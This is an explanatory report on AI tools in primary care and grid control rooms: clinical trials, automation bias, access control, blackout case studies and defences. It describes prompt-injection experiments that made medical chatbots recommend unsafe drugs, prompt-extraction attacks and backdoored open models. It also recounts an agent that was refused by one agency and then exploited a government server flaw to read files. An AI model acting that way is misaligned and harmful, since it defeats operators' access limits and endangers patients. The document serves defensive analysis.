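*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. When a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The reply takes under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. If a red pop-up appears, she must acknowledge the warning before she continues, but she can then change her decision or leave it. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

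Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

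Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The study defined treatment errors broadly, counting poor patient education as well as wrong drugs.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and supplied the model. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they were blinded, their disagreement would probably hide a real difference more often than create a false one. A more serious problem is that the raters judged notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the record and not in the care. In follow-up calls,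 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patients' outcomes directly. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore showed no clear benefit but did not rule out a useful one. Detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates.

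The trial did find better notes and a partial explanation for the missing benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. These clinicians were apparently too slow to accept good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article reporting that such "algorithm aversion" appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, most strongly among experts.

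Ignoring good advice usually does less new harm than accepting a bad draft. A patient whose clinician dismisses a correct alert gets the care she would have had without the tool, but accepting a model's draft can introduce an error that would not otherwise exist. This is a strong argument for using models to check clinicians' work where possible. Clinicians can still follow a bad alert, however, and the experts rated about 4% of the red-alert outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

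### Operators in the control room

Control room staff often have to judge advice much faster than a doctor editing a letter. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) draws on the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein developed to explain how experienced people such as firefighters decide. In this model, the expert recognises the situation as a familiar type and recalls what usually works, rather than listing options and comparing them. She imagines doing it in the current situation and acts if she sees no problem. If she does see one, she adjusts the plan or tries the next that comes to mind.

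Suppose an operator sees voltages sag at three neighbouring substations on a hot afternoon. She recognises heavy demand, remembers that switching in a capacitor bank usually helps, checks that one is available and gives the instruction. This is fast because she considers one plan at a time, but it depends on her recognising the situation correctly.

An LLM that summarises alarms could interfere at that first step. If its summary already attributes the low voltage to heavy demand, the operator may check only whether the capacitor bank would correct the voltage, and not notice that a generator has tripped. This is an inference from Klein's model and the hospital experiments. The published accounts of eGridGPT, PJM's chatbot and California's outage review don't report how often operators accepted wrong advice.

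The rates at which hospital reviewers catch errors may not apply to grid operators. In Choi and colleagues' outline of the decision process, an operator considers other operators' recommendations, reaches a consensus before acting and reassesses the grid afterwards. A doctor who signs a note alone has none of these checks. But a second operator adds little protection if both have read the same wrong summary and neither has looked at the measurements.

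Independent checking is much harder in an emergency. Choi and colleagues estimate that Texas operators could have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of February 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. At more than one alarm a second, nobody could check a model's summary against the full list. Utilities could safely measure how often operators miss wrong advice by planting it in simulator exercises, much as Biro and colleagues planted errors in messages.

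### Links, training and forced checks

Links to the source make checking quicker. NYU Langone linked every fact in its summaries to the source after its attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. NYU Langone has not reported whether reviewers now catch more errors.

MedAgentBrief, Stanford's discharge summary tool, included citations from the start. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges. The researchers concluded that physicians could identify the omissions during review. But the researchers knew of those omissions because physicians had flagged them, so the study cannot show how many went unnoticed. Citations may also do little to help reviewers catch wrongly expanded abbreviations, since the link would lead to the abbreviation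 itself, which a hurried reader could take as confirmation.

Training alone has not solved the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Patel) tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training and already knew how these models fail. Half saw correct ChatGPT suggestions on six cases, while the other half saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the six. Physicians still anchored on the wrong suggestions. Everyone in the trial had been trained, so the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

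The best evidence on forced checks comes from Penda. Its clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert, but in the first month they left almost as many problems uncorrected as colleagues who never saw the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, showed clinicians how they compared with their peers and had respected colleagues coach them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. The reduction in treatment errors grew from a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Penda made these changes close together, so the study can't separate their effects, but requiring clinicians to acknowledge alerts clearly did little by itself.

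Reviewers also need feedback on what they miss. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's original drafts with the signed versions to find errors that survived review. In the emergency department, this comparison would have pointed to abbreviations as the main weakness. The hospital could then have used an ordinary program to expand unambiguous abbreviations from an approved list and leave the rest as the doctor wrote them, so that reviewers had fewer plausible errors to find.

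## Access rights and instructions hidden in data

A reviewer can stop only the actions she is shown. Before then, a model may already have read thousands of records or sent text to another company, depending on its access rights. Hospitals and utilities designed those rights for people, who read slowly, have defined jobs and can usually tell whether an instruction in a letter applies to them.

### Access control for people

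Hospitals mostly grant access by role. A billing clerk can see codes and charges, a nurse can record doses, and only a prescriber can sign a drug order. The minimum-necessary rule in American privacy law also requires hospitals to limit staff to the information their work needs. The rule doesn't apply when a clinician requests information to treat a patient, so doctors can usually open far more charts than they ever do.

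Some charts have extra protection, such as those of psychiatric patients or the hospital's own employees. In an emergency, a doctor can override this protection by clicking through a warning and giving a reason, which hospital staff call "breaking the glass". An audit log records who opened which chart and when, and privacy officers search it for suspicious access, such as a clerk reading a neighbour's results. This system relies heavily on deterrence, because staff can open many charts but know that the log might expose misuse.

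North American utilities have to do more before they give anyone access to their more important control systems. NERC's *CIP-004-7* requires a utility to confirm the identity of each employee or contractor, check seven years of their criminal history, train them in security and establish that they need access. The utility must then compare the list of people who have access with its authorisation records every quarter, and review every account's privileges at least every 15 months. If it dismisses someone, it must end their remote access within 24 hours. These rules also have an emergency exception, which allows a utility to skip training and authorisation.

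Other CIP standards require an electronic security perimeter around the control systems and a log of successful and failed logins. Traffic can cross the perimeter only at guarded points.

### What changes when a model has the access

A model that connects through its user's own account, as OpenAI's Epic plugin does, still has much more access than most questions need. A doctor asking about one patient's potassium may be using an account that can open thousands of charts. The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and often has even broader access because one program serves many departments. If the software doesn't check who is asking, a clerk's question could return a psychiatrist's notes.

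The slow pace at which people read has also protected records. A doctor allowed to open 50,000 charts might open 20 in a day, while an agent using her account could go through thousands overnight. The audit log would show the doctor opening charts she had permission to open.

An agent can also combine data that no single employee would put together. A receptionist sees appointments and a pharmacy clerk sees prescriptions. A model that sees both might work out that a patient has HIV, even if the hospital has hidden the diagnosis from both employees. A utility may circulate its outage calendar, line ratings and substation diagrams to different teams, but an attacker with all three could work out when the grid will be weakest. Access rules set separately for each document would not prevent these inferences.

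If the model runs on another company's computers, every prompt sends text to that company. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) summarises a review of LLM security in healthcare that Clusmann and colleagues published in *Nature*. The review found that many systems run outside the hospital and that clinicians already use LLMs informally, often without official safeguards. A hospital's contract can forbid its supplier to keep patient data or train on it, but it won't cover a chatbot that a doctor uses informally.

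An Australian case outside the hospital sector shows how easily this can happen. *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the data concerned people who had applied to a housing programme after the 2022 floods in New South Wales. The public learned of the upload more than six months later. The contractor needed only access to the spreadsheet and a website, and did not have to break any technical control.

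CIP-004 also requires utilities to restrict access to information that could help someone attack the control systems. Under NERC's definition, a person has access only if she can both obtain the information and use it, so a cloud company can store an encrypted file without giving its staff access, as long as they don't have the key. But an LLM service ordinarily has to process readable text, so encrypting stored files isn't enough to prevent its staff from having access.

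Running an open model on site, as Saint-Luc does and eGridGPT's design requires, keeps the text in the building but creates another risk. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that somebody could alter an open model's parameters before the hospital downloads it. Such a model may still score normally on benchmarks, and standard safety training may not remove a hidden trigger. They want suppliers to document where a model came from and any changes made to it, and hospitals to check those records before using the model.

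### Data that a model takes for instructions

A well-written database program keeps commands and data apart. When it looks up patients by surname, the database treats anything typed into the slot for the name as a name, even if it is a command. An LLM has no such slot, because it receives the developer's rules, the doctor's question and the retrieved letter as one sequence of text. Training teaches it to give the developer's rules more weight, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will treat the letter only as information.

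Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct injection, the user types the instruction. In indirect injection, the instruction is in something the model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the user may not know it is there. Indirect injection is harder for a hospital to control because the user is an honest employee with legitimate access.

Similar confusion can occur without an attacker. Medical documents contain many instructions meant for other people. A discharge letter might ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test in two weeks, and an agent reading it at the hospital could mistakenly order the test. An equipment manual may likewise tell a technician to disable an interlock before testing. Software can't protect the agent by deleting every sentence that reads like a command, because many of those sentences contain information the agent needs.

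Hospitals regularly receive text from outside. Referral letters come from practices whose computers the hospital doesn't manage, and Goh and colleagues identify imported notes and external documents as a possible route into record systems. Any patient with a portal account can send a message that a reply-drafting tool then reads. Software converts scanned documents to text, and it may extract words that a clerk glancing at the page would miss. Images can also carry instructions directly. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Clusmann and colleagues in which instructions embedded in text or images made models significantly less accurate at detecting malignant lesions.

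Grid operators also handle outside documents. California's system reviews outage requests, which contain free text written by the equipment's owners. Vendor manuals may be a greater concern because a utility can load a manual into its chatbot and use it for years. One altered page could affect every answer that draws on it. PJM's experiment avoided most of this risk because the chatbot used PJM's own public documents.

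A warning label on outside documents would help only until someone copied the text into another document. If a doctor pastes part of a referral letter into her note and signs it, the passage will reach the next model that processes the chart as part of an internal document with a trusted author.

The possible harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. Suppose a referral letter contains text that misleads the model. If the model can only look things up, its summary might leave out an allergy. If it can prepare orders, it might present a busy doctor with an order for the wrong drug. If it can open other charts and send messages, it could disclose patients' data outside the hospital without anyone stealing a password. Goh and colleagues present injection through imported notes as a hypothetical risk. The demonstrations they cite used web pages and emails.

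### How often it worked in medical tests

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed medical experiment. It simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in 12 clinical scenarios, testing each model in each scenario three times with injected instructions and three times without.

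With the injection, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of its 36 conversations, but refused all three times when the injection tried to make it recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The injection succeeded more than 90% of the time even in the most dangerous scenarios. In 75 of the 108 conversations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

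In October 2025, the team tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models, using a refined attack five times on each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times out of five. Without the injection, none of them recommended it. Fifteen attempts at one scenario are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that a more capable model was not a sufficient defence. All six models have since been superseded.

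The results don't transfer directly to hospital records. The attacker in these tests could alter what the patient sent to the model, which gives more control than inserting a sentence into a referral letter. The models also gave advice in a chat, without a patient record, a hospital's own filters or a clinician reading the answer. The success rate is the share of attempted attacks that worked, so it doesn't indicate how often a hospital should expect an attack.

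### Defences and their limits

Since a hospital can't rely on a model to ignore hidden instructions, it has to limit what the model can do if it follows them. Goh and colleagues propose four layers of protection: verify the user and limit the number of requests, screen the input, check that each tool call is within the model's permitted scope, and ask a person to approve high-impact actions. They give reasons for this design in a viewpoint article but don't test it. Input screening is probably the weakest layer, because it looks for known patterns and an attacker can reword the instructions to avoid them.

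Under the principle of least privilege, a hospital can give an agent only the access its task requires and withdraw that access when the task ends. An agent that drafts potassium replacement orders, for example, needs one patient's laboratory results and permission to draft that one kind of order. This approach suits tasks the hospital can define in advance, like Stanford's automations, much better than a chat window, where the software can't know beforehand which parts of the chart an answer will need. The software can at least confine the conversation to one patient.

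**FHIR scopes.** A program's FHIR token contains scopes, which specify the types of record it can use and what it may do with each, such as read and search laboratory results. The server enforces these scopes, so no wording in a letter can give the model access beyond them. But scopes are often broad. Permission to read documents may cover every letter and note in the chart, including the one with the hidden instruction. A basic permission to create prescriptions doesn't distinguish drafts from active orders, so the hospital needs another rule on its server to limit an agent to drafts.

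Reading and writing can use separate accounts. One program reads a referral letter with an account that cannot change anything, and passes a few fixed fields, such as drug, dose and date, to a second program that can write to the patient's record. A hidden sentence won't fit in a date field, but tampered text can still supply a false dose, and the second program cannot detect that the text was altered. Splitting the accounts also gives little protection if the same model controls both.

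**One-way data flow out of OT.** A utility can install a device that physically passes data in only one direction, from the control network to the office network. A language model on the office side can then analyse copies of the measurements but can't send a command back, whatever it reads. It also can't have the EMS run a new calculation, so it has to use a separate solver with its own copy of the grid model. Some information still has to travel inwards, including software updates and approved outage schedules. If a language model has influenced a schedule, a person can carry its mistake into the control room through the normal process.

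**Approval for irreversible actions.** In an example from Goh and colleagues, a discharge assistant prepares changes to a patient's medicines but cannot update the medication list or place a referral until a clinician approves. The experiments described earlier found that reviewers miss many errors, and they will miss more if the approval screen shows the model's description of an order instead of the order itself. The hospital also has to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what she wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. A hospital booking assistant might remove another patient from a clinic appointment in the same way, and few people would think to list that as a dangerous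 action. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

If an agent uses a doctor's account, an ordinary audit log will show only that the doctor opened the chart. To reconstruct an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted, which version of the model it used, what text it had read, what it requested and who approved the request. A log this detailed contains patient data, so the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the record itself, as well as search it for incidents. The *Nature* review recommends local teams to oversee AI systems and central security operations centres to detect incidents across several institutions, according to EKFZ for Digital Health. A centre could connect similar odd referral letters that each hospital might dismiss on its own.

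Passwords and other credentials should also stay out of the prompt. Goh and colleagues cite a study of ten models in which attacks over several turns raised the average success rate for extracting hidden instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%. The ordinary software that carries out the tool call can hold the password, so it never needs to be included in the model's input.

### The Medicare portal incident

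In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The case is relevant here because of what the agent did after a website refused its request. No hospital had deployed the agent or given it access, and the published accounts don't mention a prompt injection.

The agent was researching medical spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent that lacked the safeguards usual in public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute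 of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time.

There the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The flaw resembles prompt injection, because the server executed text that it should have handled only as a request for data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

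The known harm was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual patient records. OpenAI said it had found "no evidence of patient records being accessed", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence so far of a broader compromise of the network.

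Detection took much longer than the intrusion. The government's systems didn't detect the intrusion at all. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI could reconstruct the agent's steps because it had kept records of its runs, but it reviewed them weeks too late to stop the intrusion.

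An instruction in the prompt to stay within certain files would not have reliably restricted this agent, because it looked for another way in when it was refused access. A hospital's server therefore has to enforce the limit, and it must not have a flaw that the agent can find. Hospitals run plenty of old software that seems secure only because few people have tried to break it.

### Could an agent hold authorised access to the bulk power system?

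People who work on grid security disagree about whether the CIP standards should ever let an AI agent operate control systems. Tom Alrich, who has long written about the standards, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they should not. He was responding to specialists who were discussing how, not whether, to extend the standards to AI.

Alrich accepts a risky technology only if users can assess the risk before they deploy it and the supplier can fix serious problems or at least warn about them. He thinks LLMs fail both conditions. Nobody can read a model's internal structure well enough to be sure that it will never disconnect a line in response to an emergency that doesn't exist. After a failure, the supplier can add a control against that behaviour but can't be certain that it won't recur in a slightly different form. He therefore opposes rewriting CIP-004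 to treat an agent like an employee who has passed the background check and the training.

Alrich asks for too much when he writes that "the grid needs 100% certainty". No relay or operator provides that, and grids maintain N-1 security because equipment fails. Most of his examples of AI causing harm came from asking Google's AI, and none involved a power grid. His better point is that engineers can list the ways a relay fails and test each one, but nobody can list everything that an agent reading free text might do.

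Setting the CIP-004 requirements against what an agent could offer shows where the analogy with an employee holds and where it breaks down.

| Requirement for a person | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Confirmed identity | A fixed combination of model version, prompt and tools, which changes with every update |
| Seven-year criminal history check | None; results from testing are the closest substitute |
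| Security training before access | Instructions in the prompt, which the agent may not follow |
| Access according to need, with regular reviews of privileges | The same rule, and easier to apply narrowly than with a person |
| Removal of remote access within 24 hours of dismissal | Immediate removal, if the agent has its own account |

The requirements that limit access carry over well to agents, but the ones that establish trust don't, so the case for allowing agents depends on making the limits strict enough that trust matters less. Supporters can point to designs such as eGridGPT, which cannot carry out its own suggestions. A utility could also give an agent a narrow role inside the perimeter, such as re-running a power flow or restarting a lost data link, and have the server reject any other request. An agent that went wrong could still mislead an operator or waste their time, but it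 couldn't open a breaker.

These designs bring the two sides closer than Alrich's tone suggests. eGridGPT avoids the hardest access question mainly by leaving control with the operator, and Alrich doesn't object to a model that advises an authorised person. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent may carry out even a minor action by itself. The Medicare incident gives Alrich's side some support, because the agent got past a restriction its developer had not meant it to cross. It also supports the view that limits outside the model matter most, since the agent succeeded through a flaw in the server.

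Alrich may underestimate the risk of LLMs that advise grid operators. In an emergency, an operator might act within two minutes on an LLM's recommendation to shed load. Yet Alrich argues that such an LLM falls outside the CIP requirements because it has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, the threshold the standards use. He may also be wrong to expect that only very naive people will follow an AI blindly, since the physicians who missed planted errors in the experiments described earlier were not naive.

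The next version of the rules does not resolve the question. In March 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved revised CIP standards, which it says enable the secure use of virtualisation (running several virtual computers on shared hardware) and other new technologies (FERC, 2026). They take effect in 2028 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). The background checks, training and access rules will then extend to the individuals who administer the shared hardware (Morgan Lewis, *Virtualization in the CIP Environment*, 2026). Because the checks still apply to people, a utility that wants an agent to act inside its perimeter would have to decide which vetted employee's authority the agent is using, and whether that employee could stop it in time.

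## How a local error becomes a blackout

Access limits can stop an agent from opening a breaker, but a model that only misinforms an operator can still contribute to a blackout. The harm depends largely on how heavily loaded the grid is. The mistake may have no effect if there is plenty of spare capacity, but when the grid is close to its limits, losing one line can start a cascading failure, in which each failure overloads the next part of the system or feeds it misleading information.

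### Three lines and a missing outage

Power divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, regardless of the limit on each one, and operators can't normally choose which line carries it. So when a line is disconnected, its power moves to the others at once.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city. Each has a limit of 100 MW, and together they carry 190 MW, or about 63 MW each. If one fails, the other two carry 95 MW each, which is within their limits, so the grid is N-1 secure.

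Now suppose one of the lines is out for maintenance. The two in service carry 95 MW each, which is below their 100 MW limit, so no alarm sounds. But if either trips, all 190 MW moves to the other and overloads it. The two lines can safely carry only 100 MW between them, because each must be able to take the whole flow alone. The operator should have moved 90 MW of supply to other routes before the maintenance began, or postponed the work.

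If an assistant's outage summary omits the maintenance, perhaps because it misread the dates on a request, an operator who relies on the summary has no reason to do either. The meters would still provide a clue by showing 95 MW on each working line instead of 63. An EMS that receives breaker positions directly from the substations would also predict the overload, regardless of the summary. The omission is most dangerous when it also enters the software's model, because the contingency analysis will then wrongly show that the grid is secure.

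The last line may not fail immediately. Its metal heats up, expands and sags, and it may touch a tree or a lower wire, causing a short circuit. During the North American blackout of 2003, one Ohio line stayed in service for more than twenty minutes while it was the most heavily loaded in its area, carrying up to 180% of its normal rating, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. An operator who knew about such an overload would have had some time to reduce it.

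A protective relay can also disconnect an overloaded line before the line touches anything. The most common type divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current. A short circuit produces low voltage and high current, so a low ratio signals a fault. The relay trips at once for a fault on the nearest 80% of the line and waits slightly longer for one near the far end. Its slowest setting, zone 3, reaches well beyond the line as a backup in case other equipment fails to act. But heavy loading on a weakened grid also produces low voltage and high current, so zone 3 can disconnect a line that has no fault.

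### Voltage and frequency

As lines disconnect, the remaining ones carry more current and consume more reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Generators can supply extra reactive power only up to a limit. Past that point the voltage can collapse, even if no line has exceeded its thermal rating. Voltage can also rise uncontrollably, as it did in Spain in 2025.

When demand exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. The eastern North American grid was so large in 2003 that a mismatch of 1,000 MW moved its frequency by only about 0.03 hertz. But a cascade can split such a grid into separate islands, and an island that had been importing much of its power suddenly has far too little. Its frequency drops, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and the shortage gets worse.

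The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Operators therefore have to act during the slower period beforehand, when they depend most on software to see what has changed.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout is the closest precedent for a silent failure of decision support. About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

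The trouble began on the network of FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest ISO (MISO) oversaw reliability across the wider region and should have warned FirstEnergy about developing problems.

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland trips | FirstEnergy does not check what another loss would do |
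| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop without warning |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line hits a tree and trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices; the grid is no longer N-1 secure |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line hits a tree and trips | Four minutes later, MISO phones about what would happen if this line failed, unaware that it has |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line trips for good | A minute later, a FirstEnergy operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
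| 16:04 | | MISO's tools return to normal automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the wider cascade begins | |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down | |

FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The EMS went on collecting correct measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to know which of its many screens to check. An EMS can sound an alarm when its own alarm system fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. IT staff knew that two servers had failed, and restarted one at 15:08. The alarm program was still frozen, but the start-up checks showed every program running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

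MISO's state estimator failed twice because its model was missing line outages. At 12:15 the model still included a line that was out of service, so the calculated flows didn't match the measurements. An analyst corrected the model but went to lunch having forgotten to turn the automatic runs, scheduled every five minutes, back on. When staff restarted them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because another line had tripped. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that this line was in service, which delayed the fix by another twenty minutes.

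A separate MISO tool made almost the same error as in the three-line example. After Harding-Chamberlin tripped, the tool's model still included that line, so the tool did not predict that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line. When Hanna-Juniper tripped, more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure that combines active and reactive power) shifted to other paths. The load on Star-South Canton rose from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%.

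People outside the control room noticed the problems before FirstEnergy's operators did. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), phoned at 14:32 to say that the Star-South Canton line had tripped briefly and reconnected. It called again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms, so he saw no problem. Soon afterwards AEP dismissed its own equipment's record of the trip as a "fluke". FirstEnergy's operators showed a form of automation bias in which people take a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. An LLM's mistaken summary of the alarms, a risk described earlier, might be even more persuasive than a lack of alarms.

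Even a prompt response to the first lost line might have been too slow, because NERC's policy gave operators up to 30 minutes to restore N-1 security and the Hanna-Juniper line tripped after 26. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load that afternoon. Elsewhere in its report, the Task Force was less certain and wrote that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. FirstEnergy did not try to disconnect load and had no automatic system that would have done so.

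A zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although the line had no fault. At the Star substation, voltage had fallen to 90.8% of normal and the line's current had reached 120% of its rating. The ratio of voltage to current, which the relay uses, was therefore about a quarter lower than at normal voltage and full rated current. The relay worked as designed, but it cut the last major route into northern Ohio from the south-east. Power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, tripping more lines, and the north-east became an electrical island with too little generation. The cascade stopped where denser high-voltage networks absorbed the swings or where an island had enough generation to meet demand, and most of New England kept its power.

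The alarm failure did not trip any lines. The lines were within their ratings when they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. FirstEnergy also did not routinely check what effect the next failure would have. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and places responsibility on the people and organisations involved. This is fair, but the software failure still mattered because the operators lost nearly an hour and a half in which they could have responded. An LLM that only advises would most plausibly contribute to a blackout in the same way, by delaying people's response to a failure with another cause.

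### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Operators had much less time in the Iberian blackout. All of continental Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:33, in the first blackout of its kind in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators. A Spanish government inquiry had already ruled out a cyberattack, according to Enlit. Neither investigation identified a cause involving an LLM.

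High-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power. Generators and shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how this control failed. Earlier on the day of the blackout, operators used agreed measures to damp power oscillations across the grid. These measures also reduced the flow on some lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

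Operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest manually. Many wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. Some conventional generators also absorbed less than the rules required.

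At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected in the Granada area. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and one second after that 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more generators. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and within two seconds its alternating-current links to France and Morocco had opened.

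Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of those links. The fastest language model in the GridMind tests took 25 seconds just to rank outages on a small network. Even with a faster model, someone would still have had to read its advice and switch in a reactor. An assistant could have affected the outcome only before the trip, for example by advising how many reactors to keep connected while the oscillations continued.

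Automatic load shedding operated in both countries, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the flow on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

### What happens when many operators use AI

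Several organisations made decisions that contributed to each blackout, so the effect of AI on a grid may depend on how many of them use it. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. Their study is a RAND working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed.

The "operators" in the simulation are power generators and load aggregators, not control room staff. Generators choose how much to produce, and aggregators choose how much demand to take on. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, and the model imposes a heavy penalty if total production and consumption don't match. The sum of the payoffs, minus this penalty, measures how well the whole grid performs. In these simulations, the best value was close to zero and worse results were negative.

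At each step, the model selects one operator at random to reconsider its choice. The probability that it picks action *a* is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u is the payoff from an action, the sum covers every action available to that operator, and T sets how strongly the operator favours the best one. A bad action is unlikely but never impossible. Operators with AI can choose from the full range of actions, while those without it can make only small changes to what they are already doing.

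Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. With only a few AI operators, performance rose close to the best value. As the number grew, more runs fell towards a stable but much worse level of around −4.5 million on the model's scale. The paper is inconsistent about where the decline begins. It describes six AI operators of each type as stable in one sentence and as part of the decline in another.

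The AI operators' wider range of choices caused the fall. Occasionally, one made a very large, bad change that the next operator often could not compensate for. For example, an operator with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such a change at each step would make at least one in about 63% of 1,000-step runs. Operators without AI also made bad changes, but these were small enough for others to correct.

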